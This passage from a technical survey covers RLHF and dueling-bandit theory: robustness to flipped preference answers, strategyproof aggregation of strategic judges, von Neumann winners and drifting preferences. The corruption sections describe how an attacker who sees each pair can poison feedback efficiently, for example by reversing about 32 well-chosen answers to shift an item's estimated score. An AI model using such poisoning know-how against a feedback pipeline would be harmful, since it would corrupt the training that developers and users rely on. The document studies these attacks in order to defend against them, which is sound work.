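Here $V_r$ is the expected total reward under $r$, and $\mathcal E$ penalises disagreement with $\hat r$, the reward fitted to the answers. The reward model can assign very low reward to behaviour that rarely occurs in the data with little penalty, so the policy learns not to rely on such behaviour. Kang and Oh bound the number of comparisons needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, assuming the answers are honest.

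### A limited number of false answers

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that sees a context in each round and compares two options. Each option has a hidden reward, which is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the difference in rewards determines the probability of winning. An attacker sees the pair and the true answer, then decides whether to flip it. The attacker can flip at most $C$ answers in $T$ rounds. Regret depends on the true rewards of both options. If the learner knows $C$, its regret is at most

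$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. With ten features and a million rounds, 1,000 flips are enough to double the bound, although they affect only one answer in a thousand.

The algorithm fits the rewards by maximum likelihood, but gives less weight to answers about unfamiliar combinations of features. False answers do the most damage there because few other answers contradict them. The algorithm gives these answers even less weight when it assumes that more answers have been flipped.

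A learner that doesn't know $C$ has to choose a tolerance $\bar C$. If the attacker stays within the tolerance, the bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$. Otherwise there is no useful guarantee. A tolerance of order $\sqrt T$ doesn't change the rate. Di and colleagues cite a result by He and colleagues (2022) that no algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data can protect against much more corruption than this.

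Under Bradley–Terry, $1/\kappa$ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues removes $\kappa$ from the $\sqrt T$ term but not from the corruption term, because the attacker can reserve its flips for lopsided comparisons, where the slope is smallest. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) also uses weighted estimation, in a setting where answers arrive late. Its algorithm had lower regret than the alternatives in simulations with corruption budgets of 10 to 20.

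Algorithms for changing preferences already provide some protection against false answers. Suppose an attacker decides before learning starts to reverse all the answers in $C$ episodes. The reversed answers correspond to a valid preference function, so the usual bound for Algorithm 1 holds for the preferences it observes. Replacing these with the true preferences adds at most $2H$ to the regret for each corrupted episode. The total is therefore at most of order

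$$(H^3SK\log(SK))^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}+HC.$$

Tsuchiya and colleagues don't state this bound, but it follows directly from theirs.

The argument fails if the attacker sees each pair before deciding whether to corrupt the answer. In the ten-item recommender, Algorithm 1 makes a uniform comparison on about 3% of first screens over a million sessions, and ignores the other answers. Once the algorithm has settled on one item, an attacker can usually recognise these comparisons because they show two different items. Reversing about 32 well-chosen answers would change an item's estimated average score by 0.01. An attacker who had to choose the sessions in advance would need to corrupt more than 10,000 for the same effect.

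A learner that observes rewards can handle both changing rewards and this stronger kind of attacker. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) proves a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T+dC$, up to logarithms, where $C$ is now the total size of the corruptions. The best bound for fixed rewards has the same form, so letting the rewards change adds at most logarithmic factors.

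When all the data are collected in advance, theorists usually assume a limit on the fraction that is corrupted. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) gave the first methods with guarantees for trajectory comparisons when an attacker has altered a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, by flipping answers or changing the trajectories' features. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this to several agents and obtains an error term proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, as in the single-agent case. More data doesn't remove this term if the corrupted fraction stays the same.

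*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) models mistakes by adding an unknown shift to the reward difference behind each answer, and assumes that most of these shifts are zero. An annotator with a large shift will probably give the wrong answer, whether from carelessness or on purpose.

### Judges who want to steer the result

Borda scores can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose five judges rank three arms, three of them as 1-2-3 and two as 2-1-3. Arm 1 has a Borda score of 0.70 and arm 2 has 0.63. If the two judges who prefer arm 2 report 2-3-1 instead, arm 1's score falls to 0.57 and arm 2 wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that annotators in RLHF can have the same incentive, because reward models implicitly rank by Borda score. Low Borda regret does not protect against this, because the regret is measured using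 the preferences the judges report.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies $k$ judges who each compare $n$ given pairs. Each judge's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with weights that vary by judge. A judge may misreport by answering as if their weights were different. The benchmark is the policy that maximises the judges' average true utility. A method is strategyproof if no judge can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

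In one of their examples, the first judge cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Option $a$ has the features $(1/2,1/2)$ and option $b$ has $(3/4,0)$. If both judges are honest, a method that maximises total utility chooses $a$, and each judge gets 1/2. But if the first judge pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the method chooses $b$. The first judge then gets 3/4 and the second gets nothing, so the average utility falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

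Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method must, in the worst case, fall short of the best average utility by at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

With ten judges, such a method may achieve only a tenth of the best possible average utility. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same judge or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can produce very poor results for the group.

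They get around this by assuming that policies can adjust the average value of each feature independently. Their method estimates each judge's weights and takes the median for each feature. If three judges give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the last judge can raise the mean by claiming 100, but the median stays at 2. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the policy whose worst plausible value is highest. A judge can then gain at most about $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$ by misreporting, where $\kappa_i$ now measures how well judge $i$'s comparisons cover the possible policies. The policy's average utility is below the best by at most about

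$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+\kappa^*k\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and more judges make it smaller. But they make the second term larger unless each also answers more questions. With ten features, 100 judges and $\kappa^*=1$, the first term is about 0.32, and reducing the second to 0.1 takes ten million answers from each judge, ignoring constants and logarithms. The same rates hold for trajectory comparisons in an MDP.

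Other papers weaken the strategyproofness requirement or add to it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* measures a group's utility by the probability that the policy chooses the group's favourite response. Its method isn't strictly strategyproof, but it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, and groups do best by naming their true favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also requires unanimity, meaning that if everyone has the same preferences, the method must choose their shared favourite. This rules out methods that always choose between the same two options.

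### Policies that no rival beats

Preferences can be cyclic even when no one corrupts them. One can then look for a von Neumann winner, which no rival beats more than half the time, instead of scoring arms against a random opponent.

Dudík and colleagues introduced this idea for dueling bandits with contexts. They look for a lottery over policies that beats or ties every other policy, where a policy is a rule that picks an arm in each context. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* describes one of their algorithms, which runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. This becomes impractical when there are very many policies, so they also give ways to approximate the winning lottery by solving a much smaller game. The contexts arrive at random, so the choice of arms doesn't affect which context comes next.

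Wang, Liu and Jin later extended the approach to comparisons of whole trajectories. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, have the judge compare two conversations after every turn instead of only at the end. Two policies start from the same prompt and continue separately. If $(s_h,a_h)$ is the first conversation up to its reply at turn $h$, and $(s'_h,a'_h)$ is the second, the objective is

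$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr\big[(s_h,a_h)\text{ beats }(s'_h,a'_h)\big]\Big].$$

A policy that plays against itself wins half the turns on average. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, no rival can win more than $H/2+\varepsilon$ turns on average, which is 2.6 turns when $H=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. A policy can win the most turns without having the better conversation at the end, so this objective and one based on final verdicts can favour different policies.

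Their optimistic algorithm, OMPO, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ policy updates, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for earlier methods. It uses occupancy measures because, for a given prompt, the expected number of wins is linear in each player's occupancy measure. The bound assumes access to the preference probabilities and counts policy updates, not human judgements.

Colaço Carr and colleagues consider interactions that may never end. In their Markov decision contests, a margin $M$ says how strongly a judge prefers one state-action pair to another, with negative values when the judge prefers the second. Let $x^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the long-run fraction of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy is optimal if, against every rival $\pi'$,

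$$\mathbb E\big[M(z,z')\big]\ge 0,$$

where $z$ is a state-action pair drawn at random from $x^{\pi}$ and $z'$ is one drawn independently from $x^{\pi'}$.

They prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, even if competing policies may use the whole history. The result requires that, under every fixed deterministic policy, the process settles into a single set of recurring states.

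A learner that knows the transitions and the margins can find such a policy with one linear program. With 50 states and ten actions, there are $10^{50}$ deterministic policies, but the program has only 551 variables and 1,051 constraints. It is this small because the rival's best reply to a given $x^{\pi}$ also solves a linear program, over occupancy measures. Duality turns the rival's minimisation into a maximisation, which can be combined with the learner's. For larger problems, an iterative method approaches an optimal policy at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of iterations. Colaço Carr and colleagues also tested a deep-learning version on 13 contests.

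Wu, Viano and colleagues and Colaço Carr and colleagues assume fixed preferences and study how quickly an algorithm can compute a good policy. Unlike Borda regret, their guarantees don't count the losses of users who see poor options while the system learns. They also use a different opponent, so a policy with low Borda regret may still lose to a particular rival most of the time.

On the other hand, both games let a judge compare options from different states, so a page of superb films would beat a page with one tolerable film. Borda losses cannot guarantee that result.

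### Results for one state

Several results about changing preferences have so far been proved only for problems in which the pair doesn't affect the next state.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* gives an algorithm, SA-MiDEX, with guarantees for Borda scores under both fixed and changing preferences. Before it can tell whether preferences are changing, SA-MiDEX has to compare every pair of different arms in turn. With ten arms and a million rounds in total, this takes about 22,000 rounds. In an MDP, it would have to do this at every state, including those it rarely reaches, and each comparison could affect the rest of the episode.

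The same paper gives a stronger result when one arm beats or ties every other arm in every round. The learner fills all $m$ places on the screen with copies of two arms and records which of the two wins. Copies of the same arm also compete with each other, which moves the win probability closer to 1/2 (with four places, 0.9 becomes about 0.77). This doesn't change which arm is best, so a standard dueling bandit algorithm can use the results. The learner doesn't need to know whether preferences change or are fixed. Its regret is at most $8\sqrt{KT}+2$ if they change and of order $\sum_i(\log T)/\Delta_i$ if they are fixed, where $\Delta_i$ is the best arm's chance of beating arm $i$ minus 1/2.

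For changing preferences and Borda scores, Hilgendorf counts only the better arm of each pair in the regret and obtains a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$. This faster rate may not carry over to an MDP, because a bad second arm can still lead to a worse state.

Drifting preferences call for a benchmark that can change too. If the best arm may change $L$ times and the learner knows when, it can restart Dueling-EXP3 after each change. The regret is then of order

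$$\big((L+1)K\log K\big)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

Nine changes increase the bound by a factor of about 2.2, but the bound becomes useless if the best arm changes in every round. Algorithm 1 could restart in the same way in an MDP, but making it detect the changes itself is harder.

Suk and Agarwal (2024) study drifting preferences with a weighted Borda criterion, in which some opponents can count more than others. The score of arm $i$ is $\sum_j w(j)\,p(i,j)$, where $w(j)$ is the weight of opponent $j$. Equal weights give the ordinary Borda score. If all the weight is on a Condorcet winner, that arm scores 1/2 and every other arm scores less, so the Condorcet winner also wins under the weighted criterion.

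Known features help when there are many arms. Wu, Jin and colleagues describe each pair by $d$ features and let the unknown weights on these features change in every round. A single duel then gives information about every arm. Their EXP3-type algorithm has regret of order $(d\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, compared with $(K\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for Dueling-EXP3. With 1,000 arms and ten features, the bound is about 4.6 times smaller.

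They also tested their algorithms on comparisons of 100 historical events, drawing the answers from a model fitted to crowdworkers' responses. After a million rounds, the versions for fixed and for changing preferences did equally well, and both had lower regret than the older algorithms. In an MDP, features that describe only the pairs would reduce the dependence on $K$, but the learner would still have to learn about each state separately.

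### Matching the model to the situation

| Situation | Most suitable model |
|---|---|
| A stream of visitors whose tastes follow the news, with every screen affecting the next | State-wise model with Borda losses |
| Stable tastes, with a few bots or careless users | Limited corruption |
| A panel of stakeholders who will have to live with the result | Strategic judges |
| Cyclic preferences, and a system that must hold up against any rival | Von Neumann winner |
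| A fixed set of honest comparisons that covers some behaviour poorly | Adversarial training against a reward model |

A recommender may face several of these problems at once. For example, sellers may strategically click on their own products while the tastes of real visitors drift. An algorithm with a guarantee for changing preferences may then serve the sellers' clicks well.

Judges who have no settled opinion don't fit any of these models neatly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot or interpret the same question differently, especially when it concerns values. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency was systematic and tended in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether a response was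 harmful. A small corruption budget would not cover so many unreliable answers, and the state-wise model would treat them as real preferences.
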